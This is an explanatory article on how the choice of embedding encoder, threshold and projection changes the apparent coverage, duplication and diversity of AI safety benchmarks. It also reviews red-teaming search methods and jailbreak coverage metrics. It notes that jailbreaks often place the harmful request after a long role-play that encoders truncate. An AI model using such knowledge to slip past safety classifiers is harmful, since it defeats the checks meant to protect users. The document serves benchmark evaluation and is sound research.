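# How the choice of embedding model affects which risks a safety benchmark appears to cover

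## How embeddings are used to build and judge safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that researchers give an AI model to measure how often it responds harmfully. The prompts ask for things a model should refuse or handle with care, such as a phishing email or instructions for a weapon. AdvBench, an early and small benchmark, has 520 prompts. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a second AI model judged each reply to those prompts as safe or unsafe, and the score was the percentage judged unsafe.

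Scoring of this kind gives every prompt the same weight. If a hundred of the 520 prompts asked for the same thing in slightly different words, nearly a fifth of the score would depend on one behaviour. A model that helps stalkers would lose no points if none of the prompts covered stalking. Benchmark builders therefore want to find repeated prompts and missing risks, preferably without reading everything. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, as having over 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. Comparing 24,000 prompts with one another would involve about 288 million pairs. Category labels are of limited help because each benchmark has its own list. BeaverTails, another of the five benchmarks compared in the paper, has fourteen harm categories.

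The usual shortcut is an encoder, a model that turns a text of any length into a vector with a fixed number of entries (768 is a common size). The vector is the text's embedding. To compare two texts, one compares their embeddings u and v, nearly always by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

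*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made it much faster to find similar sentences in a large collection. BERT, the language model it builds on, could already score how similar two sentences were, but only by processing both together. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences that way took about 50 million runs of the model, or about 65 hours. Sentence-BERT instead computes one embedding per sentence, which took about five seconds for the same collection, plus about 0.01 seconds to compute the cosine similarities.

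### How training sets the distances

Any meaning in the cosine distance between two embeddings comes from how the encoder was trained, not from the formula. When Reimers and Gurevych averaged BERT's raw outputs to make embeddings, the cosines had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with human similarity ratings over seven datasets, which is worse than averaging off-the-shelf word vectors. The correlation rose to 0.75 after they fine-tuned the same network on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

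Developers now mostly use contrastive training. They collect pairs of texts that belong together and adjust the encoder so that partners end up close and everything else ends up far apart. González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025), in *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, give the standard loss for a text aᵢ with partner pᵢ as

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(aᵢ, pᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(aᵢ, pⱼ)/τ) ]

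The sum runs over every partner in the batch, the handful of pairs that the training program processes at once. The loss is small when aᵢ is much closer to its own partner than to any other in the batch. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. González-Márquez and colleagues used 0.05, at which a partner whose cosine similarity to aᵢ is 0.1 higher than another's counts about seven times as much in the sum.

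An encoder learns what counts as similar from the pairs of texts it is trained on, and developers choose very different pairs. González-Márquez and colleagues list titles paired with their articles, questions with their answers, and scientific papers with the papers they cite. In their own experiments, they paired two short chunks of the same abstract, without any human judgement of similarity. Training on questions and answers encourages an encoder to place a request close to a text that fulfils it, and so to treat the difference between asking and telling as small. Training on citation pairs encourages it to place papers on the same topic close together, even when they reach opposite conclusions.

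The two encoders that Bennion and colleagues tried on safety prompts, MiniLM and MPNet, come in popular general-purpose versions. Their developers trained both on more than a billion pairs of texts, according to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, the documentation for the library that distributes them. Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2* page lists the larger sources for MPNet: about 726 million pairs from Reddit comments, 116 million from citations between papers and 77 million from questions that users had marked as duplicates. The developers sampled each source at its own rate, so these counts don't give each source's share of the training. A benchmark builder who uses one of these encoders relies on a measure of similarity shaped considerably by Reddit threads and academic citations. It may still work for sorting harmful requests, but this needs checking.

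Training also pushes each text away from mismatched texts, which are usually the partners of other texts in the same batch. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that in a large batch or a narrow subject, some of these supposed mismatches actually match. Suppose a batch contains two requests for phishing emails, each with its own reply. The loss pushes each request away from the other's reply, even though the two replies are nearly interchangeable. A collection of safety prompts is a narrow subject, so training an encoder on one can cause this problem.

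Length is a further mismatch. Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* page records that, in one stage of MiniLM's training, every text was cut at 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred English words. In two of the five benchmarks that Bennion and colleagues studied, the median prompt is over 700 characters long, so more than half of the prompts in those two are probably longer than any text used in that stage.

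People also disagree about what counts as similar. Reimers and Gurevych tested their encoder on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where annotators counted two arguments as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. Standard similarity datasets, which mostly contain descriptive sentences, don't use this criterion. When the test topic was missing from the training data, the encoder's correlation with the annotators fell by about seven points.

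### Removing repeats, finding gaps, scoring variety

Benchmark builders put embeddings to three uses. Semantic deduplication, the removal of prompts whose embeddings lie too close to one already kept, has the most settled procedure. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, set it out for training data, images first and then text, and it runs like this:

1. Embed every item.
2. Sort the embeddings into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each item to the nearest one. Abbas and colleagues used 50,000 clusters for images and 11,000 for text.
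3. Inside each cluster, compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Treat a pair as duplicates if the similarity is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the user picks.
5. From each group of duplicates keep one item, by default the one least similar to the cluster's centre, and delete the rest.

Clustering saves time. Comparing all pairs of 440 million images would take about 10¹⁷ computations, and comparing images only within clusters cuts that by a factor of tens of thousands. However, this misses duplicates that land in different clusters. Abbas and colleagues estimate that the procedure still caught about 95% of duplicates when they kept 63% of the images, and 89% when they kept 40%.

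They tuned ε by hand for each dataset until the result was the size they wanted. That's a sensible way to save on training costs, but it means the threshold never represented a judgement that two items were the same. Other users start from a stock value. *CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on cleaning web text, gives 0.95 as a typical cut-off; Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who built a data-cleaning library called CuratorKIT, use 0.92 in their example settings; and sample code from the chip maker NVIDIA sets ε to 0.01, which amounts to a cosine cut-off of 0.99. These numbers are not on a common scale, partly because some encoders tend to crowd all their embeddings into a narrow part of the space (anisotropy), so that even unrelated texts get a high cosine.

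The choice of encoder may matter for a benchmark even when it hardly affects a model trained on the deduplicated data. Abbas and colleagues deduplicated the same images with a second encoder, from the same family but with different training data, and then trained an image model on what was left. Its accuracy on a standard test was 66.96%, against 66.90% with the first encoder. A model that learns from some 176 million images can do equally well on two rather different selections of them. In a benchmark, however, each prompt is itself a test, so removing the only prompt about stalking leaves that risk untested. The rule for which duplicate to keep can also affect what remains. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that changing this rule preserved more pictures of minority groups.

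The second use is to look for gaps by clustering. Bennion and colleagues pooled the prompts of five benchmarks, embedded them, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and ran k-means. They compared settings using the silhouette score, which for each prompt is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the mean distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b is the mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters. They settled on six clusters, had a language model name the harm in each from a few sample prompts, and checked which benchmarks supplied each cluster's prompts. They treated a benchmark with few prompts in a cluster as having a gap there.

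Other researchers use clustering to look beyond ready-made categories. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) clustered scenarios of people in crisis to find themes that the preset list of harms had missed. *PsychoSafe* (2026) embedded the category labels themselves to merge the overlapping lists of many safety datasets. It warns that the dimension-reduction step involves chance, so a second run can assign some labels differently. Clusters can form only around prompts that somebody wrote, so clustering cannot reveal a risk that every pooled benchmark omits.

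Third, researchers can use embeddings to compute a diversity score, a single number for how varied the prompts are. The simplest score is the average of 1 − cos(u, v) over all pairs of embeddings u and v. The Vendi Score is more elaborate and estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set.

Diversity scores don't reliably measure coverage. Coverage is how much of a stated range of risks the prompts test, so it is undefined until someone states the range. Diversity is a property of the prompts alone. Twelve prompts written to the same template, one for each AILuminate category, would thinly cover that whole range, but an encoder that responds strongly to wording could give them a low diversity score. Five hundred privacy prompts in many styles and settings could score high while covering only one of the twelve categories.

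### Four prompts by hand

A small invented case shows how much room these methods leave. Prompt A asks for a phishing email to a bank's customers, B for a phishing email to hospital staff, C for a message that gets hospital staff to reveal patient records, and D for a way to buy a gun without a background check. Suppose an encoder gives them unit vectors in a plane at 0, 20, 40 and 90 degrees. The cosine similarities are then:

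| | A (0°) | B (20°) | C (40°) | D (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| **C** | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.64 |
| **D** | 0 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1 |

Set the threshold at 0.9. Two pairs exceed it, A with B and B with C.

Greedy removal goes through the prompts in order and drops any that is too close to one already kept. Starting from A, it keeps A, drops B, keeps C (whose similarity to A is only 0.77) and keeps D, which leaves three prompts. Starting from B, it keeps B, drops A and C, and keeps D, which leaves two prompts and removes the one about patient records.

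The alternative is to group prompts by chains. If A matches B and B matches C, all three form one group, even though A and C don't match. Chaining produces two groups, {A, B, C} and {D}, so two prompts remain regardless of the order. It doesn't determine which prompt to keep from the first group.

The published pseudo-code for SemDeDup differs slightly from both. It compares each item with every earlier one, including those already marked for removal. In the order A, B, C, D, it drops C for resembling B, even though B is already marked for removal, and keeps two items. In the order A, C, B, D, it keeps three. SemDeDup orders items by their distance from the cluster's centre, so adding other prompts to the cluster can shift the centre and change which of these four it keeps.

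The threshold matters as much. CuratorKIT's threshold of 0.92 gives the same result as 0.9, but at 0.95, which *CuraWeb* (2026) cites as typical, no prompts count as duplicates and all four stay. Changing the encoder while keeping the threshold at 0.9 can have the same effect. An encoder that placed the prompts at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees would give neighbours a cosine of 0.87, which is below the threshold, so all four would stay.

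The simple diversity score also rises when prompts are deleted. It is 0.40 for all four prompts, 0.53 for A, C and D, and 0.66 for B and D alone. Every deletion made the set look more varied, even the one that removed its only prompt about patient records. Someone has to choose the encoder, the threshold and the order of processing before a benchmark's duplicates, gaps or diversity can be measured.

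Bennion and colleagues, among others, treat distances between embeddings as a map of risk that shows what a benchmark covers and what it leaves out. Others question what these distances measure. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which is about measures in social science, argues that cosine similarity mixes the thing researchers want to measure with topic, style and authorship, and that they should not call it a measure of that thing before testing what it tracks.

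## The case for mapping safety benchmarks with embeddings

Supporters of embeddings point out that many safety benchmarks don't state which risks they test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 66% did not explicitly specify the risks they uncover. In about 88% of random pairs of those benchmarks, at least one has no stated list to compare. Embedding models require only the prompts, and they place every prompt from every benchmark in the same space, so researchers can look for crowded and empty areas before they agree on any categories of harm. Engineers at Galtea, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found many safety datasets but no clear categorization of the threats in them, so they clustered the prompts and drew up categories from the clusters.

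The method is also fast. Bennion and colleagues' chosen configuration took 69.8 seconds to run on one graphics processor. They estimated that they needed a sample of 8,175 prompts, which would take a person nearly 23 hours to read at ten seconds each. An encoder also applies any biases it has to every benchmark, whereas each benchmark's labels reflect a different team's judgement.

Embeddings can also expose repetition that labels hide. In an example from outside safety, SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, 2.7% of the set. A label such as "geography" would not distinguish these from other geography questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removed such repeats using embeddings from Google's Gemini model, with a cosine cut-off of 0.77, well below the default cut-offs for other encoders. *AISafetyBenchExplorer*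 (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found that the best-known ones cluster around familiar risks. It recommends checking for prompts that repeatedly test the same failure in any suite used to support claims about deployment.

### Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set of harmful requests. They embedded the prompts with MiniLM and computed the cosine similarity of every pair within each dataset. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached the threshold, and as unique otherwise. They repeated the count at thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99.

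Since nobody has established a correct threshold, they also needed a baseline for the counts. For each safety dataset, they drew a random sample of the same size from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. The sizes need to match because a prompt in a larger collection is more likely to have a close neighbour.

| | AdvBench | GSM8K, same size | HarmBench | GSM8K, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
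| Unique at 0.85 | about 11% | nearly 94% | 84% | 96.5% |
| Threshold needed for 85% unique | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

At a similarity threshold of 0.85, 16% of HarmBench's prompts were duplicated, compared with 3.5% for its baseline. AdvBench had much more duplication. Over 45% of its prompts still had a near-identical partner at 0.95, and over 11% did at 0.99, where the texts are almost exact copies.

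A gap as large as AdvBench's would be hard to explain away, and it isn't apparent from the label "harmful request". However, "11% unique" doesn't mean that deduplication would leave only 11% of AdvBench. A set of 520 prompts made up of 260 matching pairs would be 0% unique by this definition but would still contain 260 different requests.

The baseline comparison also favours maths problems more than it appears to, because each GSM8K problem has its own names, objects and numbers, while many AdvBench requests open with the same words. Golchin and Wetter knew that shared openings can raise all the similarity scores, and they chose this version of MiniLM partly to limit the effect. But they ran only one encoder, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from repeated openings and how much from repeated requests. They also assume that one prompt from each group of duplicates is enough to test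 a model on that intent.

Some repetition can be found without an encoder. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scored each pair of its 200 harmful queries by the number of eight-character strings they shared, divided by the number of distinct strings in either. At a cut-off of 0.80, this marked 38 queries as redundant, all from a single set of questions about laboratory protocols. Repeats like these don't bias the average score, but they make it look more precise than it is. With 162 effectively distinct queries instead of 200, the confidence interval should be wider by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. Matching characters only catches copied wording. The main reason to prefer an encoder is that it might also catch the same request in different words.

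### A map of five benchmarks

Bennion and colleagues went further and used embeddings to compare what different benchmarks cover. They think such comparisons help protect against "safetywashing", the practice of passing off general capability improvements as safety improvements. Besides AILuminate and BeaverTails, they included Aegis 2.0, which focuses on commercial uses of chatbots; WildGuardMix, a mixture of synthetic and human-written prompts with many jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards); and a synthetic dataset from the company Gretel, which they call GretelAI.

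They first worked out how many prompts they needed, using a standard formula for the sample size at which a difference between two groups becomes detectable:

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / d²

Here d is the size of the difference, which they set at 0.5 standard deviations. The z terms come from the chosen confidence level (85%) and probability of detecting a real difference (80%). They report n = 109 prompts per cluster, but the formula gives about 42 with these settings, so their sample was larger than it required. Allowing for up to 15 clusters in each of five benchmarks gives 109 × 15 × 5 = 8,175 prompts, or 1,635 per benchmark.

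A more serious problem is that the formula does little to ensure that the sample includes rare risks. Suppose one in a thousand of AILuminate's 24,000 prompts concerned stalking. The benchmark would have 24 such prompts, but a random sample of 1,635 would contain one or two on average, with nearly a one in five chance of containing none. An empty area on the map may therefore reflect a gap in the sample rather than in the benchmark.

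They then tried combinations of two encoders (MiniLM and MPNet), two methods of projecting the embeddings onto a plane (UMAP and t-SNE) and two distance measures (straight-line distance and Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for correlations between the coordinates). MiniLM with UMAP and straight-line distance had a silhouette score of 0.470 ± 0.024. Some other combinations scored about as well but were slower.

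The final map has six clusters. GPT-4's labels were most distinct for five of them: hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. The sixth is apparently controlled substances. GretelAI's prompts were concentrated in the privacy cluster and WildGuardMix's in the self-harm cluster. Bennion and colleagues conclude that each benchmark has gaps in areas that others cover, and they advise AI developers to compare benchmarks this way and write new prompts where coverage is thin.

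### What a silhouette score of 0.47 means

The silhouette score compares a prompt's mean distance to its own cluster (a) with its mean distance to the next closest cluster (b). When a is smaller than b, the score simplifies to 1 − a/b, so a prompt scoring 0.47 is a little over half as far from its own cluster as from the next one.

K-means creates some separation in any data, even data with no groups. The average silhouette score is about 0.4 when it cuts points spread evenly over a square into quarters, and about 0.63 when it cuts points spread evenly along a line in half. By a common rule of thumb, scores from 0.26 to 0.50 indicate weak structure that may be artificial. Bennion and colleagues took a score of 0.472 from a second run to suggest "strong thematic boundaries", which is more than the score can support.

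The projection makes the score even harder to interpret. MiniLM's embeddings have 384 entries, and no arrangement in a plane can preserve all the distances between them. t-SNE converts the distances around each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, then arranges the points in the plane to match those probabilities as closely as it can. UMAP links each point to a set number of nearest neighbours (Bennion and colleagues tried 15 and 30), then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart. Both methods are fairly good at keeping neighbours together, but they are much less reliable at preserving distances between groups, and they often create gaps that weren't in the original embeddings.

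A silhouette score computed after projection partly measures this empty space. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP can distort distances, and say they tested t-SNE alongside it for that reason. But t-SNE distorts distances too, so the comparison has no undistorted baseline. Computing the silhouette score of the six finished clusters on the original embeddings would be more informative.

They also chose the encoder, projection and distance measure largely because the combination scored well. The ± 0.024 comes from resampling the prompts, so it doesn't account for their search through several combinations for a high score. A high score also isn't evidence that the clusters correspond to harms. An encoder that sorted prompts by length, or by which company wrote them, could produce well-separated clusters. Sentence Transformers rates MPNet as the better-quality encoder and MiniLM as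 five times faster, but advises users to test models on their own task, because good leaderboard results don't always carry over.

Bennion and colleagues compared MiniLM and MPNet on cluster separation and speed. The most useful comparison for choosing an encoder would have tested whether both group the same prompts together, because two encoders can have equal silhouette scores and still group prompts quite differently. If MPNet split WildGuardMix's prompts among several clusters, the benchmark's apparent emphasis on self-harm could disappear even though its prompts were the same.

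### Where the categories came from

The number of clusters also depended on judgement. The elbow method, which looks for the point where adding clusters stops making them much tighter, suggested five. The silhouette score was highest with six clusters, at 0.455. Bennion and colleagues chose six partly because the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy of harms led them to expect a higher number. They then describe the prompts as naturally organized into six categories, although k-means returns however many clusters the user requests.

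GPT-4 named each cluster from four prompts, choosing from the same taxonomy, Aegis 2.0. If the sample had the planned size, 24 prompts (about 0.3% of the total) determined the names of all six clusters. GPT-4 could answer "Other" but never did. Using the taxonomy for names weakens the claim that a map needs no prior list of harms, because readers rely on the names to interpret the map, even though the grouping itself didn't need a list. If a cluster had covered a risk missing from the taxonomy, GPT-4 would probably have given it the name of the closest listed risk.

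WildGuardMix's category counts allow a rough check on the self-harm label. According to *WildGuard* (2024), the closest category is "Mental Health & Over-Reliance Crisis", with 1,813 of about 43,100 harmful training prompts, or 4%. The share in the smaller test set is 6%. Some prompts about self-harm may be in the category for violence and physical harm. Even if all the prompts in that category were about self-harm, the two categories together would make up only about 11% of the harmful training prompts. The largest named category, on stereotypes and discrimination, has about 15%.

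It would be surprising if WildGuardMix specialized in self-harm, since its builders put only 4% of its harmful prompts in the nearest category. The map could still be right, because these counts cover only the synthetic prompts and the others may differ. The cluster's name could be misleading if the four prompts used to choose it were unrepresentative, or the encoder could have grouped WildGuardMix's prompts by their storytelling style. About 43% of the training prompts are benign, and unless Bennion and colleagues removed these, some points in the cluster may involve no harm.

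The privacy label for GretelAI is harder to check. Gretel (2024) lists a safety dataset of 8,361 examples "across various risk categories", which is probably the GretelAI dataset, but gives no count for each category.

### Long prompts

WildGuardMix and GretelAI, the two benchmarks with the most distinctive positions on the map, have median prompt lengths of over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. Bennion and colleagues recognize that length may account for part of the difference between benchmarks. They suggest that long prompts test behaviour in realistic situations while short ones target specific weaknesses. Length also affects the embeddings directly.

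MiniLM's model card on Hugging Face describes it as an encoder for sentences and short paragraphs. By default, it discards everything after the first 256 word pieces, which are words or fragments of words. Sentence Transformers' *Computing Embeddings* equates 512 word pieces with about 300 to 400 English words, so the limit is about 150 to 200 words, or around 1,000 characters.

With the default setting, a median prompt from either of the long benchmarks would probably fit, but prompts well above the median length would not. Some in the pooled set run past 2,500 characters, and more than half of each of those would have no effect on its position on the map.

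Truncation may remove the important part of a safety prompt, since a jailbreak often begins with a long role-play and makes its harmful request at the end. If two prompts share their first 256 word pieces, MiniLM gives them the same embedding, even if one then asks for malware and the other for a forged prescription. Deduplication at any threshold would delete one of them, and a map would put both in the same place, under a label that might describe only the role-play.

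Raising the token limit may not help. Tom Aarsen, who maintains the Sentence Transformers library, tested this in *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, a Hugging Face discussion thread about MiniLM. On a search task with long documents, raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens slightly lowered accuracy, from 0.472 to 0.461 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Accuracy rose to 0.597 when he cut the texts to 32 tokens. His explanation is that the encoder was never trained on long texts and can usually identify a topic from the first few words. Relying on the first few words is fine for finding articles, but it would be a poor way to classify a prompt whose purpose only becomes clear in its last sentence.

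The limit also depends on the software. According to the maintainers' reply in luciancap001's *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, the 256 limit applies when users load MiniLM through Sentence Transformers, but not through the more general Transformers library. Golchin and Wetter set the limit at 512, which should make little difference for AdvBench's short requests. MPNet has a recommended limit of 384, according to Hugging Face's *max model size / max seq length*. Comparing MiniLM with MPNet on long prompts therefore partly compares how much text each one processes.

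Bennion and colleagues list several limits of their method. The projection loses information, and the choice of encoder constrains what the map can represent. Their 85% confidence level allows more false positives than the usual 95%. The clusters may be specific to these five benchmarks, which also reflect implicit Western views of harm. Weighting the benchmarks equally ignores how likely or serious the different harms are, and a pattern across a whole cluster may not hold for individual prompts in it. They call for further work on how encoder biases affect the results. These limits make the map more useful for deciding where to start reading than for measuring coverage.

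### Claims of new territory

Builders of new datasets also use embeddings to show that their prompts differ from existing ones. *LiteLMGuard* (2025), which introduces a safety filter for small models, reports a mean similarity of 0.13 between its dataset and AdvBench, with 26 high-similarity pairs out of 122,000. The mean is weak evidence of a difference, because most pairs drawn from any two varied collections are unrelated. In an example from Sentence Transformers, MiniLM gives a similarity of 0.10 between a remark about lovely weather and a sentence about driving to a stadium. The 26 high-similarity pairs are more informative, because someone can read them and decide whether the prompts in each pair repeat each other.

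In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) infer from a plot that their benchmark is more diverse than either AdvBench or StrongREJECT, two general sets of harmful requests. SoSBench has 3,000 prompts about dangerous uses of chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Jiang and colleagues embedded 300 prompts from each of the three benchmarks with MPNet and projected them with t-SNE. SoSBench's points covered "a much broader range" of the plot, mostly in regions that the other two left empty.

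The area that points cover on a t-SNE plot is weak evidence of diversity. The algorithm adjusts its scale around each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. This tends to spread out dense groups and shrink sparse ones, so a large patch on the plot may represent a small region of the original space. The plot is more reliable for showing which prompts are neighbours, and it suggests that, for MPNet, most SoSBench prompts are closer to one another than to anything in AdvBench or StrongREJECT. One could test this without a projection by measuring how far each SoSBench prompt is from its nearest neighbour in the other benchmarks.

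Even then, the distance might come from vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues took some of their first templates from AdvBench, replaced the keywords with technical terms, and had a language model rewrite the results for variety. They included synonyms, trade names and chemical formulas for the same substance. An encoder may place two names for one explosive far apart, which would look like two risks on the plot.

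The sampling also favoured SoSBench. Its 300 prompts included exactly 50 from each science, while the AdvBench prompts were drawn at random from a dataset full of near-repeats. A benchmark that spreads widely across the plot can still cover a narrow range of harms. Jiang and colleagues themselves note that chemistry prompts rarely involve fraud, privacy violations or sexual content.

Models' responses to SoSBench are the better evidence that it tests something new. GPT-4.1 gave policy-violating answers to about half of SoSBench's prompts but scored as low as zero on AdvBench. However, a different model judged the answers on each benchmark.

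## The case for counting risk categories or model behaviour instead

Instead of mapping embeddings, evaluators can count what they care about directly, such as the kinds of harm a set of prompts tests or the ways a model responds. The main argument for doing so concerns construct validity, which is whether a measure tracks what it is supposed to measure rather than something correlated with it.

Li and colleagues use the term "proxy presumption" for treating cosine similarity as a measure of some concept without testing whether it is one. Their examples are measures of novelty, creativity and bias, but the claim that distance measures risk coverage has the same form.

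Suppose an encoder worked perfectly, and each embedding had two separate parts: c for the kind of harm, and z for everything else, such as style, authorship and length. The cosine similarity of prompts i and j would be

cos = (cᵢ · cⱼ + zᵢ · zⱼ) / (√(‖cᵢ‖² + ‖zᵢ‖²) × √(‖cⱼ‖² + ‖zⱼ‖²))

If z is much longer than c, the similarity depends mostly on z. Say c has length 1 and z has length 3 in every prompt. Two prompts that ask for the same harm in unrelated styles then have a similarity of 0.1, while two that ask for unrelated harms in the same style have a similarity of 0.9. Deduplication at 0.85 would keep both prompts in the first pair, which test the same risk, and delete one from the second pair, which test different risks. Li and colleagues add that even without z, cosine similarity is not guaranteed to be the right way to compare the c parts.

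They also sketch a proof that training without labels can't reliably separate c from z, because any rotation of the underlying factors fits the texts equally well. This limit matters less for deduplication and maps, since rotating a set of embeddings leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. Most sentence encoders also get some guidance from the matched pairs they train on, though the pairs used for MiniLM and MPNet had little to do with harm.

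### Testing whether a score tracks the right thing

Li and colleagues demonstrate a check for this problem on an embedding-based score that predicts whether human annotators labelled a short comment as expressing gratitude. Length, punctuation and capital letters explained about 2% of the variation in the score, while a simple summary of each comment's words explained 78%. They treat this summary as a measure of topic and conclude that nuisance factors largely account for the score.

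That conclusion seems too strong. People mostly express gratitude with words like "thanks", so a summary of the words measures gratitude as well as topic. Similarly, prompts about weapons and prompts about self-harm test different things, so covering many risks partly means covering many topics. An encoder that sorts by topic may therefore be more useful for measuring risk coverage than for measuring creativity, where topic is a nuisance. Style, length and authorship remain nuisances in both cases, and experiments would have to show how much they dominate in real encoders.

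Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that propose computational measures of social concepts. Eleven gave solid evidence that their measurements were reliable, but none fully showed that the scores weren't just tracking nuisance factors. Reliability is easier to show, but a reliable score can still track nuisance factors. In the gratitude example, eight versions of the procedure agreed well (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they used only two encoders, both versions of MiniLM. Closely related encoders could easily share the same bias.

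One fix they propose is to rewrite each text so that it loses the property of interest but keeps everything else, then subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. For a safety prompt, this would mean writing a harmless request in the same style. They don't try this in their worked example.

### Filling the cells of a grid

Evaluators can measure coverage without embedding distances by listing the risks and counting how many the prompts reach. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this for red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model respond harmfully. It uses a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles, which gives 154 cells. An attack style is a way of framing a request, including asking plainly. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, assigns the risk category from the prompt and the model's reply, and another language model assigns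 the style from the prompt. Coverage is the share of the 154 cells that contain at least one prompt.

Earlier search methods often rewarded prompts for being far, in cosine distance, from those already found. Wang and colleagues object that a distant prompt need not involve a new risk or a new style, so a search can spread out in embedding space and still leave much of the grid empty. They compared three kinds of search on three target models:

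| What the search aims for | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Harmful replies and varied embeddings | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Harmful replies in every cell | 96% | 98% | 98% |

In the middle row, the search that aimed for varied embeddings filled 12 to 17 percentage points more of the grid than the search with no diversity goal, so embedding distance carries some information about risk and style.

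The bottom row is weaker evidence for the grid than it looks, because Wang and colleagues trained their method to fill the same cells that the score counts. Their method also used four prompt generators. In a separate test on smaller models, a version with several generators but no grid-based training beat the single generator that aimed for varied embeddings, so some of the gap is unrelated to how one defines diversity. However, they did use a language model that had no part in training to relabel the styles, and their method still led on a version of the score that weights each cell by how harmful the reply was.

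One prompt is also enough to fill a cell, so a benchmark with a single prompt about stalking gets the same credit as one with fifty. The prompt doesn't have to get an unsafe reply. On Gemma 2, the search filled 98% of the cells, but Llama Guard's average probability that the replies in those cells were unsafe was only about 0.62.

The percentage also depends heavily on the choice of axes. The seed prompts, which came from AdvBench and another safety dataset, filled 11% to 13% of the grid. But a benchmark with plainly worded prompts covering all 14 risks would fill only 14 of the 154 cells, or 9%. The low figure may therefore reflect a lack of varied styles more than missing risks. Wang and colleagues accept that a different list of styles could change the absolute scores, and they leave measuring that effect to future work.

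### Counting the policies a model breaks

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, start from written safety policies, each of which describes a whole class of violations. For policy p and language l, let x(p, l) be the number of unique prompts that a search finds, within a fixed budget, that make the model break the policy. With P policies and L languages,

Coverage = (1 / PL) × Σₚ Σₗ [x(p, l) > N]

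The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues set the budget at 10,000 attempts and N at 1,000, so a policy counts as covered when more than a tenth of the attempts succeed. A prompt counts as unique if its bigram similarity to every successful prompt already found is below one third. Bigram similarity is based on the two-item sequences that texts share, so this step needs no encoder.

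The number of policies a model breaks depends on the model as well as the prompts, so it differs from the benchmark's coverage. Hu and colleagues gave the same English prompts to several models. Llama 3.1 broke 9 of 14 policies, Qwen 3 broke 10, and Qwen 2.5 and Mistral each broke 11. A model that never broke a policy would score zero, however thorough the test. As Hu and colleagues say, a higher value can mean either a better search or a less safe model. The measure helps identify which policies a particular model often breaks, but it can't show which risks the prompts leave out.

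It also doesn't measure variety within a policy. A thousand successful prompts could differ in wording and still concern one topic, so Hu and colleagues separately count the distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy. They embed and cluster the prompts to do this, so the count again depends on the choice of encoder.

Policy and topic counts can move in opposite directions. Training the prompt generator on successful examples raised coverage from 9 policies to 13, while the average number of topics fell from 196 to 182. When Hu and colleagues removed similar examples from the training data, again using embeddings, the generator reached 346 topics but covered one policy fewer. Someone who looked only at policies would have preferred the generator with about half as many topics. But the topic counts might change with another encoder.

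### Coverage inside the tested model

Software engineers judge a set of tests partly by how much of a program's code it runs. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, apply this idea to the tested model's hidden states, the vectors that it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose 100 harmful prompts, balanced across the risk categories of interest, and record the model's hidden states for them at four middle layers. This is the calibration set.
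2. At each layer, subtract the mean hidden state μ and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which the hidden states vary most.
3. For each test prompt x with hidden state h(x), compute its activation along each direction vⱼ, which is fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ).
4. Compute six coverage scores from these activations and average each score over the layers.

| Score | What it measures |
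|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of directions on which some prompt's activation exceeds 5 |
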